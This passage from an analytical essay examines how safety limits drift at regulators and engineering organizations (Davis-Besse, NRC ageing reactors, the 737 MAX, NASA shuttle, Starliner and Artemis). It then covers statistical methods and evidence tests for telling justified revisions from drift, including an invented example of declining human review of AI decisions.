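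Long had spent 16 years promoting risk analysis at the NRC, but he thought this model was too incomplete for the decision. It omitted both corrosion of the lid and the nozzles where the worst damage later turned up. It also made an inspection seem less urgent, even though the analysts needed inspections to improve the model.

### What reached the NRC

In 2000, an NRC inspector stationed at Davis-Besse was shown rust and boric acid on the lid. According to GAO, the NRC's inspectors did not know that such signs could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully report them. The agency also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which meant fewer inspections. Headquarters staff had recognized in an internal memo of December 1994, a little over seven years before workers found the hole, that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid. They did not treat this as a short-term problem because some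 analyses suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength.

This resembles structural secrecy, because different people had pieces of the warning and nobody put them together. But the operator, FirstEnergy, also misled its regulator. According to the NRC (2011), the company had to pay $5.5 million for lying to the agency and failing to follow critical requirements. The NRC's risk analysts had assumed that workers had cleaned the lid during earlier shutdowns, and dry boric acid does not corrode a clean lid.

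The inspector had seen some of the evidence directly, so FirstEnergy's dishonesty is only part of the explanation. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, notes that an NRC memo described the agency's own work during the 2000 shutdown as evidence of an institutional failure.

### Relaxed limits for ageing reactors

The Davis-Besse case involved one plant and a few weeks. The Associated Press' *U.S. nuke regulators weaken safety rules* (2011), based on a yearlong investigation, described limits that the NRC had relaxed for ageing reactors in general. Reporters repeatedly found the same sequence: equipment fell out of compliance, industry and government studies concluded that the existing standard was "unnecessarily conservative", and the NRC loosened it.

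One of these limits applied to the steel vessel around the reactor core. Radiation gradually makes the steel brittle, and engineers track this with a "reference temperature" that rises as the steel becomes more vulnerable to cracking. The NRC first raised the limit on this temperature to 50 percent above the original, and in 2010 to 78 percent above the original. The second increase was only about 19 percent above the limit then in force.

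Another limit applied to valves meant to trap radioactive steam in an accident. The general standard allowed each valve to leak 11.5 cubic feet per hour. In 1999 the NRC let plants apply for a combined limit of up to 200 cubic feet per hour for four valves. That is about 4.3 times the 46 cubic feet per hour that four valves could leak under the general standard, though the Associated Press says permitted leakage rose by as much as 20 times. Some plants exceeded even the relaxed limit, including a reactor in Georgia that reported 574 cubic feet per hour in 2007.

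Former regulators and engineers told the Associated Press that analysts adjusted their assumptions until a worn plant passed, a practice they called "sharpening the pencil". Gregory Jaczko, then the NRC's chairman, denied that staff were changing requirements simply to reduce them. The NRC responded publicly that it endorsed changes only when they kept safety acceptable, and that some changes made the rules stricter. It also said it made important safety decisions without regard to their cost for operators. That claim is hard to reconcile with an earlier statement about Davis-Besse. The NRC's director of reactor regulation had told the Inspector General that the agency should consider the "business case" as long as it maintained safety.

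The investigation does not establish that the original limits were necessary, and some may have been needlessly strict. The reason for the reviews is more worrying. If a regulator re-examines a limit mainly when plants are failing to meet it, it will find and correct limits that are too strict but have less reason to look at those that are too lax, because plants meet them easily. Over time the rules will loosen, even if every study is honest.

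Donn (2011), in *NRC and Industry Rewrite Nuke History*, reported that when the NRC renewed old licences, its paperwork sometimes matched the operator's application word for word, and that the agency did little on-site inspection to verify it.

Political pressure on the NRC has since become more open. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That order was a formal, public decision, unlike the informal change in the standard of proof at Davis-Besse.

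### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. US law allows this because manufacturers have far more engineers than the FAA.

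The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its final report, published in September 2020, found that having Boeing employees do certification work for the FAA created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA, including that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

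FAA managers had also overruled several of their own specialists, who thought that debris from a failed engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. The managers accepted Boeing's case for keeping the design. The cables played no part in either crash, but the dispute is evidence of how the FAA made decisions.

After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency gave pilots instructions on how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came before the new software was ready. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator had accepted temporary measures for what it expected to be a short period.

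In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them. The FAA had already taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of those certificates again, in alternate weeks.

### Which features recur

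The table compares the cases. For the ageing reactors, it relies on the Associated Press's account, parts of which the NRC disputes.

| Feature | NASA's reviews | Davis-Besse | Ageing reactors | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer relied on analysis by those it oversaw | Yes | Yes | Partly, through joint research | Yes |
| Cost or schedule favoured carrying on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers overrode specialists who wanted more caution | Yes, before Challenger | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
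| Overseer formally relaxed a written limit | For O-rings, not foam | No | Yes, repeatedly | No |
| Operator deceived the overseer | Vaughan found no deliberate concealment | Yes | Not alleged | Yes |
| People doing the checking worked for the operator | Yes | No | No | Yes, for delegated work |

Dependence on the operator's information and pressure to carry on appear in every case. Deception and reliance on the operator's own employees appear in only some, so neither is necessary for limits to move. The ageing reactors are the only case in which the regulator repeatedly and formally loosened general rules, and Davis-Besse is the only one in which staff voted a second time on a different question.

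The comparison also suggests that having a separate employer only partly protects overseers against letting limits move. NASA's safety engineers worked for the organization they were checking, which helps explain why they had so little influence. The NRC's staff did not work for FirstEnergy and had the legal power to shut down its reactor. But they still relied on the company's account of the reactor's lid, and many wanted proof that only the company could provide.

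## What NASA's reforms changed and how long they lasted

After each shuttle accident, investigators told NASA to set up a safety organization independent of the shuttle program. NASA already had a poor record of maintaining such organizations. In the early 1960s, the human spaceflight program funded a reliability and quality office, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. NASA built a strong safety program after the Apollo fire of 1967. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, the program kept its name, but most of its important functions disappeared or passed to contractors.

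### The reforms after Challenger

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made its recommendations in June 1986. NASA carried out the technical ones more fully than the organizational ones.

| Recommendation | What NASA did | Position by early 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the booster joint and test it at every operating temperature | Grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint | The new joint had not failed |
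| Make project managers answer to the shuttle program instead of their own centres | Moved the program's management from Johnson to headquarters | Management had returned to Johnson in 1996 |
| Create a safety office with direct authority across NASA | Created the office without that authority | Each centre's safety staff still answered to its director |
| Match the flight rate to the available resources | Stopped launching private satellites | The budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and the space station set the launch schedule |

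The head of safety at headquarters could advise the centres but did not command their safety staff, who also relied on funding from the programs they checked. As budgets shrank, NASA handed some of its safety oversight to contractors.

Senior officials nevertheless believed the shuttle had become much safer. In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior spaceflight official, told Congress that NASA had cut the risk by more than a factor of five. He added that five-minute launch windows, which nobody would have attempted a decade earlier, were becoming routine. Hamlin's later estimates are less favorable because of the new tank foam.

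In 2000, an independent review team warned the shuttle program against accepting risk "solely because of prior success". Less than three years later, Jerry Smelser used that reasoning to argue for launching STS-113. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that by then NASA had returned to several habits of the Challenger years, including too little concern about departures from expected performance.

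### An authority without a schedule to meet

The Board asked for a stronger safeguard, an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. If it had existed in October 2002, shuttle managers could not have decided on their own to classify the foam loss on STS-112 as an "action" rather than an anomaly.

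NASA's version relied on technical warrant holders, senior experts with their own budgets and chain of command. The agency also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which could run the independent tests and analyses that safety staff had lacked before Challenger. One of the center's early tasks was to review recurring anomalies, the kind that had received less attention once people classed them as "in family".

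An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, found in the summer of 2005 that NASA had met 12 of the Board's 15 conditions for launching again. NASA had not fully stopped the tank from shedding debris, toughened the orbiter against impacts or developed a reliable way to repair the heat shield in orbit. Discovery launched that July anyway, and a one-pound piece of foam broke off its tank.

Seven members of the group added a dissent to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They warned that the assessments, taken one at a time, "may leave an impression of accomplishment" that was incomplete. Checking recommendations one by one has the same weakness as checking flights one by one, because an organization can pass most of the checks without anyone judging how it makes decisions.

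### Simulating the authority's decline

NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the new authority. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated the authority with a system-dynamics model, in which quantities such as workload, experience and risk raise or lower one another over time.

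Dulac and colleagues started with a small model of the years before Columbia. In one feedback loop, successful launches raised managers' expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. In another, fixing problems made people complacent, so they put less effort into safety. Accidents usually took years to follow, so the reduced effort seemed harmless in the meantime. Risk rose and fell in cycles, climbing unnoticed while the program appeared successful. They concluded that people should examine safety most carefully when a program looks highly successful.

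The full model linked nine smaller models covering technical risk, launch rate, ageing shuttles, safety budgets, staff and their skills, the quality of safety work, learning from incidents, managers' sense of success, and the authority itself. In one early test, contracting out more work barely changed the risk until NASA could no longer oversee the contractors properly, and then risk climbed steeply.

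Dulac and colleagues then ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the settings for the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for decades. Even in those runs, its effectiveness declined after a strong start, because people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere.

In the remaining runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then lost it. It had too little money, staff or support to cope with its workload. At first, when more incidents came in, its experts investigated faster. Once they reached their limit, they cut corners, their fixes worked less well, and more incidents followed. Managers eventually responded to accidents by spending more on safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to make use of the money. Overwhelmed staff began issuing many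 waivers to keep the shuttle flying, although the Board had wanted the authority partly to control waivers.

In the simulation, waivers accumulated only when risk was already rising fast, so counting them would have been a poor way to detect the problem early. The number of incidents under investigation was an earlier warning sign. Dulac and colleagues also suggested tracking whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry influence.

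They also found a weakness in the real design. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers who also worked for the projects they were assessing, so some of the authority's information came from people still exposed to production pressure.

In the simulation, fairly small differences in staffing and support could determine whether the authority lasted or collapsed. That result is more useful than the share of successful runs, which is not the probability that the real authority would succeed. The modellers built the loops for complacency and workload into the simulation, drawing on accident reports, interviews and personal experience, so it cannot confirm that NASA works this way.

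The warrant system did not last long enough to test the prediction. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, NASA moved technical authority into the engineering organizations at its centres.

### Two objections to a launch

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching Discovery on mission STS-121. NASA had removed the section of foam that broke off the external tank in July 2005, but still had to deal with the ice-frost ramps, foam covers over 37 metal fittings on the tank. Engineers tested a new ramp in a wind tunnel, and it failed. They disagreed about what to do next, and SpaceNews reported that NASA administrator Michael Griffin settled the matter in April by deciding that Discovery would fly with the old ramps while engineers worked on a better design.

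The heaviest piece known to have come off one of these ramps weighed about 0.09 pound. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pound could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. NASA's engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning such damage was likely at some point in about 100 flights. The program formally classed the risk as unacceptable. According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), no shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category.

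NASA planned only about 17 more flights. If "probable" meant an even chance over 100 flights, the chance of catastrophic damage was about 11 percent over 17 flights and 0.7 percent on any one of them.

At the June readiness review for STS-121, the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against launching. O'Connor had also questioned the case for flying STS-113 in 2002, but everyone at that review ended up signing the certificate. In June, he and Scolese wrote on the certificate by hand that they were "no-go", but did not object to the flight because the crew was not in danger. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that propulsion engineers from three centres had also called the risk unacceptable.

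Griffin disagreed with the rating. He also argued that even a catastrophic hit would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. Astronauts in a damaged orbiter could shelter on the space station until another shuttle, Atlantis, came for them. Griffin was therefore willing to risk the vehicle, and the program with it, to finish the station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. He said he would not want to continue the program after another major incident.

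One weakness of the rescue plan was that Atlantis would have had to launch with the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that this would be a tough call. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

### Open acceptance compared with drift

Griffin's decision differed from drift because he knowingly crossed a limit in one step, in public, and gave his reasons. The official rating stayed at "unacceptable", even though he thought the rating was wrong. Before Columbia, managers had reclassified foam damage until it no longer seemed to breach any limit. After the STS-121 review, anyone preparing the next flight could still see that the ramps failed the criterion, and could ask whether the station and a rescue shuttle would be available again.

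A named official's signature does not achieve this by itself. L. Michael Weeks signed the waiver for the booster joint in 1983, and officials kept relying on a backup ring that the waiver did not mention. The STS-121 certificate was more useful because it recorded the objections and the condition on which the objectors would let the flight go ahead.

An exception made openly can still start a drift in acceptance criteria. NASA intended to use the old ramps for several flights. O'Connor said that concern about them had been falling as engineers learned more, although "we haven't changed the design". Better data can justify less concern, but concern can also fall simply because people get used to a hazard.

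The decision also departed from the Board's plan, under which the launch would have had to wait for a new ramp or a waiver from the technical authority. Griffin was answerable for the schedule, and he was able to override the two officials whose job was to judge the risk on its technical merits because the rules did not make their objections binding. STS-121 was closer to the opposite of drift than to an example of it, but that depended on Griffin's willingness to hear the objections and state his reasons openly.

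### Starliner's unexplained anomalies

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and for a time it could not move forward or fully control its direction. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's administrator wrote that investigators of those flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". Tests before the first flight, in 2019, had suggested that the thrusters could get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem. This resembles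 the early O-ring decisions, in which engineers settled on a local explanation and the shuttle flew again.

NASA's classification of the 2024 flight is clearer evidence that its limit moved. Officials had declared the 2019 flight a "high-visibility close call". In 2024, with two people aboard, they at first declared neither a close call nor a mishap, although the cost was about a hundred times the $2 million threshold for a Type A mishap, the most serious category. Isaacman wrote that concern for the program's reputation had influenced the decision. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap in February 2026.

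The independent investigators interviewed 66 people, some of whom felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe instead of Boeing having to show it was safe, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. If they were right, the burden of proof had moved back to where it was before both shuttle accidents. The schedule added to the strain, because for 41 months of the five years before the flight, the planned launch date was never more than six months away.

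The decision about how to bring the astronauts home went better. NASA tested thrusters on the ground, heard strong objections to using Starliner, and returned it empty in September 2024. A different thruster failed on the way down, and if the one remaining backup had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. The process was an improvement on 2003, when Columbia's managers refused even to look for damage, although people who attended the 2024 meetings described shouting and distrust.

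One reform that followed the Columbia accident helped expose these problems. Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to report every year on NASA's compliance with the Board's recommendations, as NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* explains. The panel can only advise, but a program manager cannot abolish it. In its report for 2025, the panel criticized NASA's failure to declare a mishap and asked for rules requiring NASA to declare mishaps promptly.

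SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes two further warnings from the panel. NASA had bought an undeveloped spacecraft under a fixed-price contract for services, which made it harder for its engineers to oversee the design. The agency was also on course to shrink to about 15,000 staff by the end of 2026, its smallest workforce since 1960. Both are reasons to worry about the tipping point in the MIT model, beyond which NASA could no longer oversee its contractors.

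Isaacman has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. NASA plans another flight without a crew, due in January 2027 according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026). The condition for flying a crew is strict and public, so it will be easy to tell if NASA relaxes it.

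### The Artemis heat shield

Orion, NASA's capsule for carrying astronauts to the Moon, lost chunks of its heat shield on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022. Investigators found that gas had built up inside the shield until pieces cracked and broke off. The next capsule, for the crewed Artemis II mission, already had its shield. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, that shield was even less permeable than the first, which makes it harder for gas to escape.

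Replacing the heat shield would have taken two years, R&D World reported. NASA kept the shield and changed the re-entry path to expose it to less heat. NASA also argued that a new manufacturing process would bring its own uncertainties.

Two former astronauts disagreed about the decision. Scientific American reported that Charlie Camarda, a heat-shield specialist, objected that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew. Danny Olivas, who had served on an independent review of the damage, supported the flight, but in a CNN interview carried by KEYT he described its shield as "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts.

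In January 2026 Isaacman invited both men to question NASA's experts. He told them at the start that he had already accepted the plan, according to an account quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. NASA could therefore use the meeting to explain the decision to the critics, but their questions were unlikely to change it.

NASA handled this anomaly better than it had handled foam before Columbia. Its engineers found a physical cause and changed the flight path to reduce the danger, and even a supporter of the decision called the shield deviant. But Camarda's objection was sound, because no capsule had flown the new path with this shield. Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and its crew returned safely. After one safe flight, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the risk is 95 percent, by the formula used earlier for the shuttle,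 so the case for the shield still depends almost entirely on NASA's tests and analysis.

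## Telling a justified revision from drift

The safe return of Artemis II cannot show whether NASA had learned enough about its heat shield or had just got used to it. Such cases are often hard to judge because organizations sometimes have good reason to loosen a limit. People usually set a first limit with little data, so they guess, often on the strict side.

Excessive strictness can also waste money or cause harm. In medicine, for example, withholding the right treatment can kill a patient, as can giving the wrong one. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle proposed by the researcher Heimann. A new organization starts out determined to avoid actions that cause accidents. When accidents stay rare, its managers look for precautions that seem to waste money and relax the ones they consider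 too conservative. Heimann expects this to end in a major failure, but sensible managers would also drop precautions that really were wasteful.

Aviation regulators have loosened one limit about sixfold with good results. When piston engines were unreliable, US rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. Jet engines proved far more reliable, so regulators extended the limit in stages, checking how often engines shut down in flight, until some twin-engine aircraft could fly up to 370 minutes away. The greasing interval for the tail screw that failed on Alaska Airlines flight 261 also grew in stages, about eightfold. The size of a change does not show whether it was justified, so an observer has to examine how and why each limit moved.

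### An alarm that never sounds

In an invented example, a company lets AI systems make consequential decisions, and people review 90 percent of them. Each quarter the reviewed share falls by 4 percent of its previous value, so after t quarters it is 90 × 0.96^t percent. An oversight body has set an alarm to sound if the share falls by 5 percent or more from one quarter to the next. A second alarm sounds in any quarter when the share is more than 20 percent below the original 90 percent, which means below 72 percent.

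| Quarter | Share reviewed | Fall since last quarter | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 86.4% | 4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 4% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 4% | 18.5% |
| 6 | 70.4% | 4% | 21.7% |
| 9 | 62.3% | 4% | 30.7% |
| 12 | 55.1% | 4% | 38.7% |

The alarm with the fixed reference sounds in quarter 6. The alarm with the moving reference still has not sounded after three years, when people review only about 55 percent of decisions. The moving reference limits how fast the share can fall but not how far, so the decline could continue until people reviewed almost nothing. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would not solve the problem, because the share falls about 15 percent a year and an alarm with a 20 percent allowance would never sound.

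Whether an alarm sounds also depends on which measure it tracks. In the first quarter, the share of decisions that nobody reviews rises from 10 to 13.6 percent, a relative increase of 36 percent. An alarm set for 5 percent relative growth in that share per quarter would have sounded in all 12.

A fall in the share of decisions that people review may still be justified if the AI systems have become more reliable or people have stopped checking trivial decisions. But with a fixed reference, someone has to give that reason in quarter 6, while people still review 70 percent of decisions.

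Aviation already uses a fixed reference of this kind. According to Universal Weather's *Safety Management*, the UN's civil aviation body, ICAO, measures practical drift from a system's expected performance at initial deployment. ICAO considers some drift normal even in the soundest companies, so finding it is a reason to investigate but does not prove carelessness.

### Adding up small departures

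Measurements also fluctuate. The reviewed share might drop for a quarter because several reviewers were on holiday, and an alarm sensitive enough to catch slow drift could sound each time this happened. Statisticians handle this with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up departures from a baseline. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to a statistics program, recommends the method for gradual drift without a sudden shift.

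SAS's *XCHART Statement* gives the formula for detecting a rise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k), with S(0) = 0

To detect a fall, the sign of z(t) changes:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) − z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the distance of the latest reading from the baseline, in standard deviations, and is negative when the reading is below the baseline. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. By default, JMP sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect. Because the sum cannot go below zero, a run of good quarters does not offset a later decline. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold, h.

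A worked example in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* uses k = 1/2 and h = 5. With those settings, an unchanged process sets off a false alarm about once in 465 readings, or once in 116 years if readings are quarterly. An oversight body that takes quarterly readings could therefore lower the threshold h, accepting more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings.

Suppose the reviewed share again starts at 90 percent but now falls by only 1 percent a quarter, and normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Ignoring this fluctuation, the sum is 0 in quarter 1, 1.2 in quarter 4, 3.4 in quarter 6 and 6.8 in quarter 8. The alarm sounds in quarter 8, when people still review 83 percent of decisions. The fixed alarm with a 20 percent allowance would not sound until quarter 23.

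A Shewhart chart, the usual alternative to CUSUM, checks each reading separately, typically against limits three standard deviations from the mean. JMP's *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart* cites a 1976 finding by the statistician Lucas that a form of CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart.

A CUSUM loses this advantage if people keep re-estimating the baseline from recent data. Suppose that in the example above, staff reset the baseline to the current share once a year and restart the sum at zero. The sum never gets above about 1.2, so after ten years the alarm has not sounded, although people now review only 60 percent of decisions. If staff reset the baseline every quarter, each reading is only about 0.3 standard deviations below it. That is less than the allowance k, so the sum never rises above zero.

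Re-estimating the standard deviation can do similar damage. If analysts calculate it from years when the share was falling, they count part of the decline as ordinary fluctuation, and each new departure looks smaller than it is.

An organization needs a new baseline after a justified change, because otherwise the alarm would keep sounding. It can run two charts, one measured from the latest approved level and the other from the original. The baseline can also be a chosen standard instead of a past average. *Control charts*, iTeh Standards' summary of an international standard on the method, describes subtracting a "target/reference value" from each observation. An oversight body could use the level it first approved as that value and keep it fixed.

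### Judging a single revision

An alarm shows only that something has changed. To judge whether a revision is justified, an observer can start by asking for new evidence about the hazard. The cost of a delay is not such evidence, and another run of safe outcomes usually adds very little, as the shuttle's record showed. NASA approved STS-113 without any new evidence about foam. It did have new evidence for the O-ring decision of March 1984, from Thiokol's laboratory tests, but that decision also turned out badly, so new evidence alone is not enough.

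It also matters whether people gathered the evidence before they wanted to proceed. Someone who already wants a looser limit can keep commissioning studies until one supports it. If each study has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding the looser limit safe, ten independent studies have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one such result. Former regulators described a similar process at the NRC as "sharpening the pencil."

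Applied strictly, though, this test would rule out nearly every revision, because people seldom study a limit unless it constrains someone. The twin-engine rule changed because airlines wanted to fly more direct routes. A more workable test is whether the analysts wrote down, before they had the results, what they would measure and which findings would leave the limit unchanged.

The observer should then check whether the proposal gives the total change from the original limit. The NRC's second increase in its limit on brittle reactor steel looked modest only because the first had already raised the limit by half. This is the easiest of the tests, since it requires only the old documents. The evidence also has to support the total change. An analysis showing that the new limit is about as safe as the last one is of little use if nobody showed that the last one was safe.

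The hardest thing to establish is whether the same evidence would have tightened the limit if it had pointed the other way. Probability theory requires this symmetry. Suppose a reviewer is 80 percent confident that a looser limit is safe, and thinks a planned test has a 75 percent chance of going well. If a good result would raise the reviewer's confidence to 90 percent, a bad one must lower it to 50 percent, because the possible results have to average out to the starting point:

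0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80

A reviewer who would approve the looser limit whether the test result was favourable or unfavourable is not using the test to decide. Nobody can observe what a reviewer would have done after a different result, but how they responded to earlier unfavourable results is a good guide. For example, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint after the severe erosion on flight 51-B. He then waived it for every later flight, so the limit did not get narrower in practice.

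Someone with the authority to relax a limit can also do so legitimately without new evidence, if they decide that the benefits justify more risk. Michael Griffin's decision to launch STS-121 was partly a decision of this kind. An observer should then expect to find the change recorded as a decision to accept more risk, with the name of the person who made it. A claim that the activity has become safer does need evidence, and people who are drifting often make it without any.

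An organization that knows these tests can write its paperwork to pass them. The tests work best when the person applying them has no stake in the outcome and can see the drafts and data as well as the final document.

### Matching revisions to events

A single revision can look reasonable through luck or careful drafting, so a series of revisions is better evidence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test for AI developers' published safety policies. Revisions should come after new safety information if a developer's staff are learning, but after competitive events, such as a rival's model release, if their standards are drifting.

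Barkett and colleagues call this a partial discriminator. They argue that AI development has the conditions for normalization of deviance, but concede that their evidence, including policy revisions and the departures of safety researchers, also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

They make another prediction, that drifting policies will become more permissive while learning will qualify or strengthen the thresholds. This is less useful, because it would count a justified loosening as drift. The extensions of the twin-engine rule would fail. The direction of a revision is informative only in combination with what came before it:

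| What happened before the revision | Expected if people are learning | Expected if the limit is drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring evidence about the hazard | Loosen | Loosen |
| Worrying evidence about the hazard | Tighten | Leave alone or loosen |
| A rival's release, with no new evidence | Leave alone | Loosen |

Revisions that follow reassuring evidence fit both explanations, so fewer cases are useful for telling them apart. Some events also belong in two rows. For example, a rival's new model puts commercial pressure on other developers, and may also show them that a danger is larger or smaller than they thought.

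Revisions may also follow rivals' releases by coincidence. Suppose rivals release important models at random, once a month on average. An unrelated revision would still have a 63 percent chance of coming within 30 days after a release, and the chance that all six revisions of a policy would do so is about 6 percent. With a 14-day window, the chance for all six falls to about 0.3 percent. But the shorter window could miss revisions that were responses to rivals, because companies may take longer than two weeks to rewrite a policy or may act before a release they expect. The analyst should choose the window before looking at the dates.

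A cumulative sum chart can show when a regularly measured quantity, such as the share of decisions that people review, began to shift. According to JMP, the slope of the plotted points changes where the shift occurs. If the share fell, an analyst can then check whether the decline began after a reassuring study or after a round of staff cuts, even if nobody announced a change of policy.

Telling a justified revision from drift requires a starting point. Barkett and colleagues warn that when a technology is too new to have a mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline. Practice changes constantly, so the baseline does too. A first limit is therefore worth writing down, even if it is a guess.

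### Whether hindsight creates the pattern

Critics of the theory object that people who know a disaster happened can read almost any earlier compromise as a step toward it. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, an article on safety in healthcare, calls it "a seemingly universal truth" that early warning signals come to light after major accidents. This pattern would be strong evidence for the theory only if such signals were rarer in organizations that had no accident.

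The safety researchers Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that people often interpret an accident afterwards to fit a theory they already hold, so even accidents may fail to disprove a safety theory. Normalization of deviance can be defended in this way. If a limit changed before an accident, a supporter of the theory can call the change drift, and if the written limit stayed the same, as with the shuttle's foam, the supporter can say that practice drifted away from it.

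*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) criticizes drift explanations for presenting an accident as a departure from a rational, optimal decision made in advance. The criticism is fair when the original limit was a guess, but an acceptance criterion can drift even if its first limit was wrong. It has drifted if the limit moved a long way without anyone deciding on the total change, and people can check that before they know the outcome.

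In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the 1988 accident in which part of an Aloha Airlines jet's fuselage failed in flight to dispute the assumption that a failure always implies an error and could in principle have been foreseen. An "epistemic accident" results from a belief that engineers had good grounds to hold but that turned out to be false. If such accidents are common, investigators will sometimes mistake reasonable beliefs for normalized deviance. The failure of Challenger's O-rings does not fit this category well, since Leon Ray and John Miller objected to the joint in writing eight years before the Challenger accident.

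Documents like theirs are the best defence against hindsight, because their writers did not know what would happen. Researchers could also give independent reviewers the decision records of many organizations with the outcomes removed. If the reviewers could not pick out the organizations that later had accidents, hindsight would probably account for much of the apparent pattern.

Even records from the time can be ambiguous. In a 2013 study described by Sedlar and colleagues, Dillon and three colleagues counted the anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions. Reports declined before both accidents, and the researchers thought engineers had probably come to regard some anomalies as normal. But reports would also decline if engineers were fixing the problems. Comparing the reports with a physical count that nobody had redefined, such as the number of dents in the tiles, would help separate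 the two explanations.

### The organizations nobody investigated

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*, argued that engineers and managers who keep adjusting a system in response to past success make it less likely to succeed, and that this "continues until a serious failure occurs". Anyone who studies only failures will find that the adjustments ended in one. Organizations that loosened a limit and had no accident are rarely investigated.

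In a hypothetical group of 1,000 factories, 10 have a major accident, and investigators find that all 10 had been relaxing their limits.

| Other factories that also relaxed their limits | Accident rate among all that relaxed |
|---|---|
| 900 of 990 | 10 in 910, or 1.1% |
| 90 of 990 | 10 in 100, or 10% |

The overall accident rate is 1 percent. In the first case, an observer can learn almost nothing about the danger from the relaxing of a limit. In the second, it is a serious warning, even though the ten accident reports would be identical in both cases.

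The published research does not supply the missing number. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 33 on high-risk industries. Most were conceptual articles, analyses of accident reports or case studies. The reviewers counted 21 that relied on secondary data and seven case studies among the rest. A single researcher coded all the texts, and the reviewers did not grade the papers' quality because the usual criteria do not apply to conceptual work. They describe the model they built from the papers as preliminary and untested.

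Barkett and colleagues overstate this review when they cite it as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector examined. The reviewers found their papers by searching for "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", and dropped those that did not use either idea. Agreement among the remaining papers therefore shows that writers in many industries find the theory useful, but not how common the process is or how often it causes harm. Barkett and colleagues are more careful about their own three cases, which they chose for their detailed records. They say these cases cannot show how often such dynamics end in failure.

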